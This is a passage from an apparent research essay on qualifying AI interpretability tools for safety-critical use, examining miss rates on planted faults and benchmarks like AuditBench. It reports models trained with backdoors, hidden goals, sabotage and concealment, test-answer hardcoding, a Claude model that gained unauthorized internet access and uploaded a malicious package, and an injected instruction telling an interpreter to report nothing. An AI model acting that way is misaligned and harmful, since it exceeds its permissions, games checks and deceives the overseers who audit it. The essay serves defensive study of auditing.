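An AI interpreter fits both descriptions, since it uses AI and helps people develop an AI model. A carmaker might therefore find general advice on tool confidence in ISO/PAS 8800 but nothing specific about the language model inside the interpreter. Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* lists ISO/PAS 8800 among the standards that refer to clause 11 of ISO 26262, which allows either route.

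Research on AI-based engineering tools is also at an early stage. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Isaku et al., 2025) sets out a research agenda for using large AI models to develop systems such as robots and autonomous vehicles. It lists safety and certification among the challenges common to every phase of development. One future use it describes is having a model detect anomalies in system logs and sensor data. If the model reported none, engineers would find that answer as hard to check as an interpreter's null report.

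### The cost of checking everything

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company's sparse autoencoder splits the coding assistant's activity into 16,000 features, and an analyst needs five minutes to examine each one. Examining them all would take about 1,330 hours, or more than eight people working full time for a month. If the interpreter flags 40 features, the analysts can check them in less than three and a half hours, but checking its claim that the other 15,960 are harmless would take nearly as long as examining all 16,000.

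Reading a random sample takes less time, but it is better at catching common mistakes than rare ones. An analyst can read 300 features in 25 hours. If the interpreter mislabels one feature in ten, the sample should contain about 30 wrong labels, enough to reveal a problem. If only one of the unflagged features belongs to a trigger, the chance that the sample includes it is less than 2%.

The company might use a second interpreter to save the analysts' time. If each interpreter misses 10% of triggers and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if half of each one's misses happen because their shared autoencoder fails to represent the trigger, at least 5% get past both, and a third interpreter with the same autoencoder would still miss that 5%.

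The nuclear task force gives a similar warning about reactor systems that use separately written programs as backups for one another. Total independence is extremely hard to demonstrate and usually impossible, so engineers can't simply multiply the programs' failure rates. The task force prefers systems that do the same job by different means, such as one that shuts down the reactor at high temperature and another that responds to pressure. By the same reasoning, the company would learn more from testing the assistant's behavior than from searching the same features again.

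FAQ D.7 concerns a qualified tool that checks an unqualified one, so a company that replaced its analysts with a second interpreter would have to qualify that interpreter. This would again require choosing requirements and measuring detection rates.

Without a qualified tool to check its output, the company can use the interpreter only for leads. These could still be valuable. If the 40 flagged features include part of a trigger, the analysts may find it on the first day instead of in the third week, which would give the developers more time to fix the model before release. If the interpreter flags nothing, the analysts still have to read all 16,000 features.

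## The case that a general-purpose tool cannot be qualified

Qualification could relieve the analysts of that reading, but only if the company can specify what the interpreter should find and test whether it finds it. Some engineers doubt that anyone can do this for a tool built on a general-purpose language model. In *AI-Based Tooling*, a talk at a workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, Charrier (2026) asked whether an AI tool could earn certification credit without human involvement, and whether anyone could estimate how many false positives and false negatives it would produce. Nobody seems to have published a full version of this objection for AI interpreters, but one can assemble most of it from DO-330 and recent experiments with interpreters.

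### The missing specification

A team can test its code checker at TQL-5 because two engineers who know the coding rules will agree on whether a given line breaks one. Even when a macro hides the comparison, they will agree that it breaks the rule once somebody thinks of macros.

People ask an interpreter much vaguer questions, such as what a component does or whether a model is hiding anything. *Specifications* (2024), which argues for clearer specifications in language-model engineering, distinguishes a description of what a task should accomplish from the information needed to check the result. It finds that both are ambiguous for most tasks given to language models, partly because people write them in ordinary language. "Does this model have a hidden goal?" is ambiguous in both ways. Experts could disagree about whether an assistant that flatters its users has a goal of pleasing them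 or only a habit picked up in training. If the interpreter answers no, there is no known correct answer to check that against.

The problem gets worse above TQL-5, where the tool requirements must cover every function, including those the user did not ask for. A static analyzer might have a few dozen features. The language model inside an interpreter can also translate Portuguese, write sonnets and give legal advice, and its developer cannot list everything it can do, because users keep finding new abilities. The developer must also describe the tool's architecture. They can state how many layers the model has, but would struggle to explain what each part contributes, which is what people want interpreters to do for other models.

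### Six tasks with published answers

The closest thing to an answer key in interpretability is an explanation that human researchers have already published. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent against such explanations for six tasks. For each task, earlier researchers had identified a circuit, the set of components that produces a particular behavior, and grouped its components by function.

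| Task | What the target model has to do | Target model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Name the person who receives the drink | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Complete the end year of a war that began in 1732 | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | Supply the last letter of "CEO" | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
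| Colored objects | Recall the color of one of several objects on a table | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Recall which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

MLP layers are the parts of the network that process each word position separately, without moving information between positions.

After the agent had explained each component, Claude Opus 4.1 sorted the components into groups using only those explanations. Another language model, GPT-5, acted as judge, matching one of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

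Haklay and colleagues calculated three scores. The first was the share of components whose explanation the judge matched to the correct published group. For the second, the judge matched the explanation of each whole group, and the score was the share of the group's members that the original researchers had also placed there, averaged over the groups. For the third, a program rather than the judge paired the agent's groups with the published ones to get the most overlap, then counted the components that fell into matching groups.

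For comparison, they also built a simpler system that gave the same language model a fixed set of experimental results for each component and asked for an explanation in a single pass, so the model could not request follow-up experiments. Both systems scored fairly well, though neither consistently matched the human analyses. The agent made 6,382 calls to its instruments and did about as well as the simpler system.

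This could mean that the extra experiments contributed little, or that the scores were too crude to show what they contributed. The judge had to choose from a short list of descriptions, with only two in the greater-than task, so even a vague explanation could lead to the right choice. A company that used a test like this to qualify an interpreter might be unable to tell a thorough tool from a superficial one.

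### Problems with the answer key

The published answers may be wrong or incomplete. On an acceptance test based on them, the agent would have lost marks for doubting the "previous-token" head that attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. In the entity-tracking task, the original researchers had labeled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which pick out the object in the box that the question asks about. When Haklay and colleagues ran all 40 on 500 examples, only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of them. One head did so in 17% of the examples, and in 66% its output pointed most strongly to a wrong object from the prompt. "Value fetcher" is at best a loose description of many of these heads, although a head that is right 30% of the time may still be helping, since each prompt mentions several objects. An interpreter that correctly reported that the label was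 loose could fail the test.

Memorization is a more serious problem for a qualification test. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, without showing it any experimental results. It named the original paper and listed heads and their functions, including all three that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the experiments, Claude had never mentioned that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. Its answers also contained mistakes, which made them look like real investigation.

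For the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said every time that it did not know the published findings. It still guessed a sequence of steps much like the published one, because there are few sensible ways to find an object in a list of boxes. A tool can therefore pass a test on a familiar kind of circuit by guessing well, then do badly on one that works in an unexpected way.

To see how much the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before the model saw them. They shuffled the numbers from each instrument and mixed them with the real ones:

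noisy result = (1 − *α*) × original result + *α* × shuffled result

The model received the true results at *α* = 0 and only shuffled ones at *α* = 1. Accuracy on the indirect-object task fell substantially once *α* was above 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain the scores. But at lower settings accuracy barely changed, even when half of each result was noise. The experiment could not show whether the model picked out the real pattern at those settings or filled in the answer from memory.

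Comparing final answers also leaves out how the interpreter reached them. A researcher who reaches a conclusion by luck gets the same score as one who reaches it by careful experiment. This matters most for a null report, where a reviewer has little to judge except the search.

### A test that needs no published answer

Haklay and colleagues proposed a way to score the agent's groups without any human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines which words it draws information from, called KQ, and another that determines what information it passes on, called OV. The researchers swapped each set separately on 40 examples and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is the average of the two effects:

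*d*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD<sub>KQ</sub> + √JSD<sub>OV</sub>)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predictions before and after the swap are identical. A program uses these distances to calculate a silhouette score for each head, (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. Scores near 1 mean the groups are tight and well separated, and negative scores mean heads tend to resemble a different group more than their own.

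| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average | Correlation with published grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

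The last column shows whether runs with better silhouette scores also agreed more closely with the published groups. They did in four tasks, but in Pythia-160M the two were essentially unrelated. The test covers only attention heads, and the results leave out the greater-than task, where MLP layers do the comparing.

A larger limitation is that the test scores only the grouping, not the explanation. An agent could group the three name-copying heads together, describe them as punctuation heads and still receive a full score. In the acronym task, the agent's best run scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published groups. The agent may have found a better grouping than the experts did, but confirming that would require the independent answer that the test was meant to make unnecessary. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and do not claim it solves the other problems.

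Scores from language models don't fill the gap either. Researchers often have one language model explain a sparse-autoencoder feature and another score the explanation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, tested four such scoring methods on two target models and found that the scores depended on choices in the evaluation procedure rather than on stable properties of the features. A company could therefore raise its interpreter's score by changing the evaluation procedure.

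### Building circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) offers the best reply so far. It uses 84 small models that other researchers had built from short written programs, instead of circuits that people had explained. One of the models calculates, at each position in a sequence, what fraction of the letters so far are *x*. For the sequence c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Because the program is available, anyone can see that one component detects the letter *x* and another does the averaging.

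The 84 models contain 163 such components, and Khan and colleagues assigned each component one of five labels, such as "indicator" for the detector and "aggregator" for the part that averages. A predicted label is either right or wrong. They left out the two models of the indirect-object task in case an agent had memorized the answer.

The HyVE agent observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the component, with up to three attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it chose the right label for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it correctly described the whole model's task in 83% of cases. Its written descriptions of individual components were weaker, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1 from two language-model judges. The judges' ratings agreed well with people's ratings on a sample.

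Most of the problems arose in testing the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same language model, but it intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model, so testing a tool on tasks with known answers does not rule out shortcuts.

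Performance also changed with the kind of target. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and none wrong. Gemini, which had written the best explanations of the small models, got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a signal that only accompanied the answer as a cause. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but the reversal is a good reason to name the target family in the operational requirements and test on it.

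An AI agent can also check the research process directly. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that reviews interpretability research by running its code. It answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code runs and whether a second attempt gives the same result. On 30 projects, it caught 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers found and reported 51 that they had missed. When it couldn't run code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%. The human results are a rough standard, because the reviewers were three of the paper's own researchers and only one reviewed each project.

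A checklist like this would catch an interpreter that never loaded its target, but it would not show that an otherwise sound search had looked in the right place. It therefore strengthens the evidence for a null report without establishing that the report is correct.

Khan and colleagues weaken the objection but don't remove it. They show that an interpreter's question can have a right answer if somebody narrows it enough and builds the targets to match. The trigger search that the company wants to qualify has a right answer, because a phrase of up to ten words either makes the assistant write insecure code or doesn't. A search for hidden goals doesn't have one, at least until people agree on what counts as a hidden goal.

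### Qualifying one function

Supporters of qualification can also reply that the company doesn't need to qualify the whole language model. O'Reilly's *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification* defines a software tool as "a computer program or a functional part thereof". The company could therefore try to qualify only the trigger search, not the sonnet writing.

Section 11.1 of DO-330, on multi-function tools, applies when an applicant wants to qualify only some of a tool's functions, or to qualify different functions at different levels. Suppose a static analyzer can also rewrite code to remove the faults it finds. For Level A software, the rewriting function needs TQL-1 because it could insert an error, while the search for faults may need only TQL-5. The applicant must then show that the less rigorously qualified function can't affect the other's output. Otherwise, a memory error in the search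 might corrupt the rewritten code.

This is the same protection that keeps an unqualified tool from interfering with the tool that checks it. Pothon recounts that the committee first asked what "partitioning", a term from airborne software, would mean for a tool, and decided that it did not directly apply. The team has to describe the protection mechanism in the tool's architecture and plan how to verify it, and someone must confirm that it works.

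Section 11.1 also contains a note that, as Pothon explains, limits the rules, including the one on protection, to tools that contain functions above TQL-5. If the company uses its interpreter only for the trigger search and qualifies that search at TQL-5, it doesn't have to separate the search from the model's other abilities or even list them.

The exemption is less generous than it may seem. At TQL-5, the team tests the tool from the outside. These tests might reveal that the model's other abilities interfere with the search, but only if the interference happens during testing.

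### Whether shared weights can be separated

Suppose the company also lets the interpreter write training examples that go straight into the assistant's training. This use could introduce errors into the assistant, so it needs qualification at a level between TQL-1 and TQL-4, and the company now has to protect this use from the interpreter's other functions.

Part of this is ordinary engineering. The company can start a new session for each function so that nothing carries over between them. It can keep the model's weights in read-only storage and restrict each session to the instruments it needs. Bai and colleagues noticed a risk that their reviewing agent would modify the files it was reviewing, so they restricted its access and monitored the files for changes.

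These measures separate the data and the instruments, but the same weights still write training examples and search for triggers. A programmer can find and remove the code for an analyzer's rewriting function, but nobody can identify the weights that write training examples and show that the trigger search does not use them. Instructions tell the interpreter which function to perform, but it might still do something else. For example, if the target's text contained a sentence telling the reader to report no problems, the interpreter might obey that sentence instead of analyzing it.

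In the case of the memorized circuit, one of the model's abilities may have affected another. The researchers wanted the model to interpret experimental results, but it could also recall published papers, and they could not tell from the explanations alone which ability had produced them. Running two copies would not help, because both would remember the same papers.

The company might try to classify the language model as an external component, DO-330's term for outside routines that a tool relies on, such as those that manage files or allocate memory. At TQL-1, the team's tests need to exercise only the functions of such a component that the tool uses. But a file routine has a documented result for each request, while the language model does the reasoning that the interpreter exists to do. The company would therefore still have to specify and test that reasoning.

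Until somebody can show which weights a function depends on, an applicant cannot convincingly demonstrate protection inside a language model. An authority could accept another argument, since DO-330 is only one means of compliance, but the applicant would have to invent it.

### Which uses survive

The objection does not apply to an interpreter that only suggests leads while analysts still search all the features. The analysts do not rely on the language model to find everything, so it does not matter that nobody can specify it.

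Open-ended explanation belongs here too. Khan and colleagues think the immediate value of such agents is in helping human researchers, and they want those researchers to still be able to see failed or unfinished experiments.

The company could also qualify the interpreter to replace the analysts' reading, provided the fault is as definite as a trigger phrase and the prompt tests continue. TQL-5 requires neither a list of functions nor protection. The company would have to build its own test targets and keep them unpublished, so that the interpreter could not have memorized the answers. It would also have to check the logs of passing runs, since a correct verdict might come from a guess. If the company wanted the interpreter to replace a general search for anything suspicious, it could not write operational requirements that cover the analysts' job, and the qualification would fail when those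 requirements were reviewed.

In principle, the company could drop the prompt tests for software at Levels C and D, where criterion 2 still leads to TQL-5. At Levels A and B, criterion 2 leads to TQL-4, and the objection holds because the company can't describe every function of the language model. A record of successful use might make up for some missing evidence, but it can't provide that description. The same problem rules out sending findings straight into retraining at all four levels.

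## Whether a miss rate measured on planted faults holds for real ones

To qualify its interpreter, the company with the coding assistant would have to run it on models whose faults it already knows. A team testing a static analyzer can write an unguarded division in a minute, and it will be the same fault a careless programmer would write. Nobody has a comparable supply of models that picked up a hidden goal in ordinary training, so researchers train faults into models on purpose and count how many an interpreter misses. The resulting miss rate applies to real faults only if the planted ones are about as hard to find.

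### Real faults that pre-release audits missed

Evidence about real faults is scarce, but Anthropic published some in 2026, after its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four incidents. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same partner. The prompts told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

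Anthropic's audits before release had found milder forms of the same recklessness, but Anthropic admits in its assessment of the incidents that they gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no solution within its scope. A suite of planted faults would have had the same gap unless somebody had thought of that situation.

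The first search for incidents also missed one. It relied on an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts, and found three incidents. It overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and the fourth was among them. Staff came across it while collecting files for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe.

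The wider search was a rare test on real faults, but finding all four incidents proves little. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it began the search.

Once somebody finds a real fault, developers can use it in later tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could therefore give Mythos 5 to an interpreter as a target with a known natural fault. But a collection of such targets would leave out the faults that everybody missed, which matter most when an interpreter reports nothing.

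### Training a fault into a model

Several recent experiments take their targets from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. A third is cheating on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests.

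The researchers planted each behavior in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluators who had observed the behavior.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the behavior when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore used a program to coax confessions out of the models, rewrote the replies to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the edited replies. A stronger variant, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the first release reports that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after KTO. For models trained on conversations,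 the rate fell from about 9% to 1%.

Training a model to have a fault does not guarantee that it will have it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the low end of the 95% confidence interval for its margin over ordinary Qwen3-14B had to be above 20 percentage points. Seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had concluded from a different test that their Qwen models displayed the behaviors, so the six that failed may have weak faults rather than none. But if those six had no fault and the company counted them anyway, an interpreter that found every real fault would have a measured miss rate of 46%.

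Planting can also leave traces that a natural fault would not. In the original KTO training data, an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user message in place of the assistant's reply. As a result, some models answered a question and then made up the user's response. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about a fifth of the 11,060 transcripts they scanned, nearly all from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. A company building its own targets would need to look for such traces, because an interpreter might learn to recognize them instead of the faults.

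### What the AuditBench investigator found

The interpreter in these experiments was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and change the target's instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it with chat alone and with each of 12 extra tools, 16 times per target. After a fixed amount of work, the agent submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another language model counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

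| Extra tool | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion in batches: the target continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches: the target writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches: the target continues replies that somebody else has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
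| Honesty steering: the tool pushes the target's internal activity toward honest answers | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second language model to write up to 100 inputs at a time, and none of them examined the target's internals. The same techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of target. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. Batch text completion reached 82.6% on document-trained models even after KTO, but no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the conversation-trained models with KTO. The company could therefore get a low or high miss rate for the same interpreter by choosing how to plant the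 faults.

Good evidence often failed to help the agent. On the model that hardcoded test answers, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. Honesty steering hurt the agent's performance, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent spent its time on those. A qualification test therefore has to cover the whole interpreter, since testing only its instruments could make it look better than it is. An automated auditor's results can also be sensitive to the information and resources people give it, as *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found in audits of coding agents.

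The scoring rule suits a tool that supplies leads, because analysts can check all ten guesses, but it is less suitable for a tool whose verdict will be accepted without further checks. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used the same investigator with a stricter rule: a run counted only if the final report named the exact preference, such as a liking for owls. But the instructions told the investigator to look for a preference of some kind. That hint would be fair in a test of the trigger search, since the operational requirements name the kind of fault, but it would not be available in an audit for unknown faults.

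AuditBench has a bigger drawback as a test of null reports. The agent's instructions state that the target has a planted fault, so the agent has no reason to report finding nothing. The published results also include no audits of fault-free models, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from them.

### A blind audit with benign models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign versions as fault-free comparisons. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

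On its own, the automated agent flagged only one of the three sabotaging models. It almost always noticed the sabotage when it summarized individual conversations, but those findings were missing from the overall report on thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring conversations. If the company had relied on the overall reports, it would have had no warning about two of the three models.

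The miss rate also depended on the benign models used for comparison. The same agent could have missed two of the same three saboteurs or none, depending on how well those models behaved. Both misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released, so the two subtler saboteurs' average scores did not stand out. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three unaided if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

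The saboteurs were easier to catch than a deceptive model would be, because the researchers had not trained them to hide their sabotage from auditors. Their sabotage also extended to some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

### Searching for a hidden goal

A hidden goal is harder to plant than a single bad habit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried to create a model that did whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that described 52 odd biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, along with new ones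 described in a prompt, so it seemed to have learned a general aim.

Four teams of people then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

| Team | Access | Found the goal? | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 31 hours |
| 3 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 10 hours |
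| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | More than 70 hours |

The three teams that succeeded did so by finding the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of one of the collections of training text they received. One of the third team's two routes depended on an accident. The program that wrote the documents tended to reuse certain names, and a search for "Carlos Mendoza" led the team to one of the documents. If a goal came from the combined effect of many ordinary examples, there would be no such document to find.

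Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the same target to an AI investigator. It found the goal in about 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations. They had developed the investigator on this target, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Interpretability tools have improved since then. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. Anthropic tried it in the same auditing game, noting that the earlier tools had worked by helping the auditor trace odd behavior back to training. *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, a post on the blog of the software vendor MindStudio, reports a success rate of 12% to 15% with the new method and under 3% without it. By those figures,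 the method more than quadrupled the success rate, but the auditor still missed the goal at least 85% of the time.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models describe their own faults. They trained a small add-on using hundreds of models with planted behaviors, then attached it to models that were not used in the training. One was a reconstruction of the model that tried to please reward models. It disclosed 16 of the 52 biases with the add-on, compared with two when the researchers questioned it without the add-on, but it never stated the aim behind them. A company that tested only for individual behaviors might conclude that an interpreter was good at finding hidden goals when it could find only the behaviors those goals produced.

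### How many planted faults a test needs

Even if planted faults were perfect copies of real ones, most of these experiments would be too small to establish a low miss rate. The rule that required 29 targets for a 90% detection rate also gives the number for any other miss rate *m*. At 95% confidence, the interpreter has to find all of *n* independent faults, where:

(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

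If *m* is 5%, *n* must be at least 59. The table gives the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence.

| Targets, all found | Miss rate could still be as high as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | The saboteurs that Bowman caught |
| 4 | 53% | The known incidents in Anthropic's wider search |
| 7 | 35% | The screened Qwen models, on all of which the new detection method worked |
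| 14 | 19% | One target for each AuditBench behavior |
| 59 | 5% | |
| 299 | 1% | |

If the interpreter misses one target, the company needs more targets, 93 in total, to support the same claim that its miss rate is below 5%.

AuditBench runs each tool 16 times on each of 56 targets, but those 896 runs are far from independent. With chat alone, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but rarely identified the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. More runs on the same behavior mostly confirm the earlier results, so the 896 runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

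Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of runs per behavior (64 here) and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. If *ρ* were 0.5, the 896 runs would provide as much information as about 28 independent trials. If all the runs on each behavior succeeded or failed together, they would provide only as much as 14. An interpreter that found all 14 behaviors every time might therefore still miss nearly a fifth of behaviors of the same general kind.

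For its trigger search, the company could plausibly build 59 targets with different phrases and security flaws. It would also have to vary the training method, or all 59 might share a trace that revealed them. Inventing 59 unrelated hidden goals and confirming that each model had learned its goal would take far more work.

### Whether real faults are harder to find

Testers of ordinary software tools face a milder form of this problem. The errors they seed in a program may be simpler than the ones programmers make by accident, so an analyzer's score on seeded errors may overstate how well it finds real ones. But the code stays the same whether or not anyone is checking it, while a language model can behave differently when its input looks like a test, and developers can train it to deny what it does.

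Some evidence suggests that natural faults would be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behavior through narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of the model's internal activity. A fault that grew out of months of varied training might be spread more widely. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on normally learns what one original model is like and then describes what later training changed. In tests of two AuditBench behaviors, the models described the behavior in 22% and 26% of answers when it was introduced afterwards, but in only 8% and 10% when the original model already had it. The company's monthly releases share a base model, so a similar tool might overlook a fault that was already in the base model.

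AuditBench may be too hard in one respect, because its models were trained to resist questioning. A model with an accidental fault may have had no such training. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal what it did. The audits missed the fault because no test had reproduced the circumstances that brought it out.

A model's statements can be unreliable even when it isn't deliberately concealing anything, though. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite good evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later ran a new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, on the transcripts of the incidents. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. An interpreter that relied on the target's own account could make the same mistake, and a suite of models trained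 only to deny their faults would not reveal that weakness.

Planted faults are most realistic when the real fault would also be planted, as in the tampering with training data that the company fears. Shenoy and colleagues imitated such an attack by training nine models to comply with encrypted harmful requests while refusing the same requests in plain language. Using the add-on and five guesses per attempt, they identified the loss of refusals in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once in seven of the nine models. The add-on's training had included no encrypted text, so some skill at finding planted faults carries over to faults that other people plant differently. But a real attacker who knew about the interpreter could keep trying methods until one escaped detection, so the company would need a separate team to do the same.

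Adding more triggers of the kinds already in the company's suite doesn't show how often an interpreter misses other kinds. Suppose it misses 5% of the kinds in the suite, but 20% of real triggers are of a kind nobody planted, and it finds none of those. Its real miss rate is then 24%, which is the 20% plus 5% of the remaining 80%. Testing it on another thousand triggers of the familiar kinds would make the 5% estimate more precise without changing the real miss rate.

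Requiring the interpreter to match the analysts on the same targets avoids this difficulty only if an artificial fault is equally easy or hard for both. It may not be, because in AuditBench the ranking of the tools changed with the training method. Tools that examine the target's internal activity raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with weaker concealment training, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on both kinds of KTO model. An interpreter could likewise beat the analysts on one kind of planted trigger and lose to them on another, so the company would have to compare them separately on each kind it expects to face.

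## Whether varying outputs and changing versions rule out qualification

Any miss rate the company measures applies only to the interpreter it tested. A code checker lists the same violations every time it reads the same file. An interpreter may find a trigger on one run and miss it on the next, and a few months later the company may want to replace the language model inside it. Aviation once allowed teams to qualify only deterministic tools, but in practice that rule is a smaller obstacle for interpreters than the rules on changed tools.

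### Four kinds of variation

People call language models non-deterministic for four different reasons, one of which is random sampling. A model gives each possible next word a score, and a program converts the scores into probabilities and draws a word. The probability of word *i* is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*), where *z<sub>i</sub>* is its score and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the interpreter is choosing which of two phrases to test next, and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6. It picks the higher-scoring phrase 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% of the time at 0.5, and every time at 0. The company can remove this variation by setting the temperature to 0 or by fixing the seed, the number from which the program generates its random draws. But if the lower-scoring phrase is the trigger, an interpreter at temperature 0 will pass over it in every run.

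Two runs can also differ at temperature 0 because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total rounds to 1,010. On the chips that run language models, the order may depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. The differences are tiny, but when two words have nearly equal scores, one can change which word the model outputs, and the rest of the run may then differ too. Engineers can prevent this with software that always adds in the same order, though this usually makes the model slower. A customer of a hosted service can't normally make that change.

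A third kind of variation comes from wording. Even a repeatable model can give different answers to two requests that mean the same thing to a person. The company can keep its own instructions constant, but much of the interpreter's input comes from the target, and each monthly release of the coding assistant will phrase its answers a little differently. No setting removes this sensitivity, so the company has to measure it by testing the interpreter on targets whose answers vary in style.

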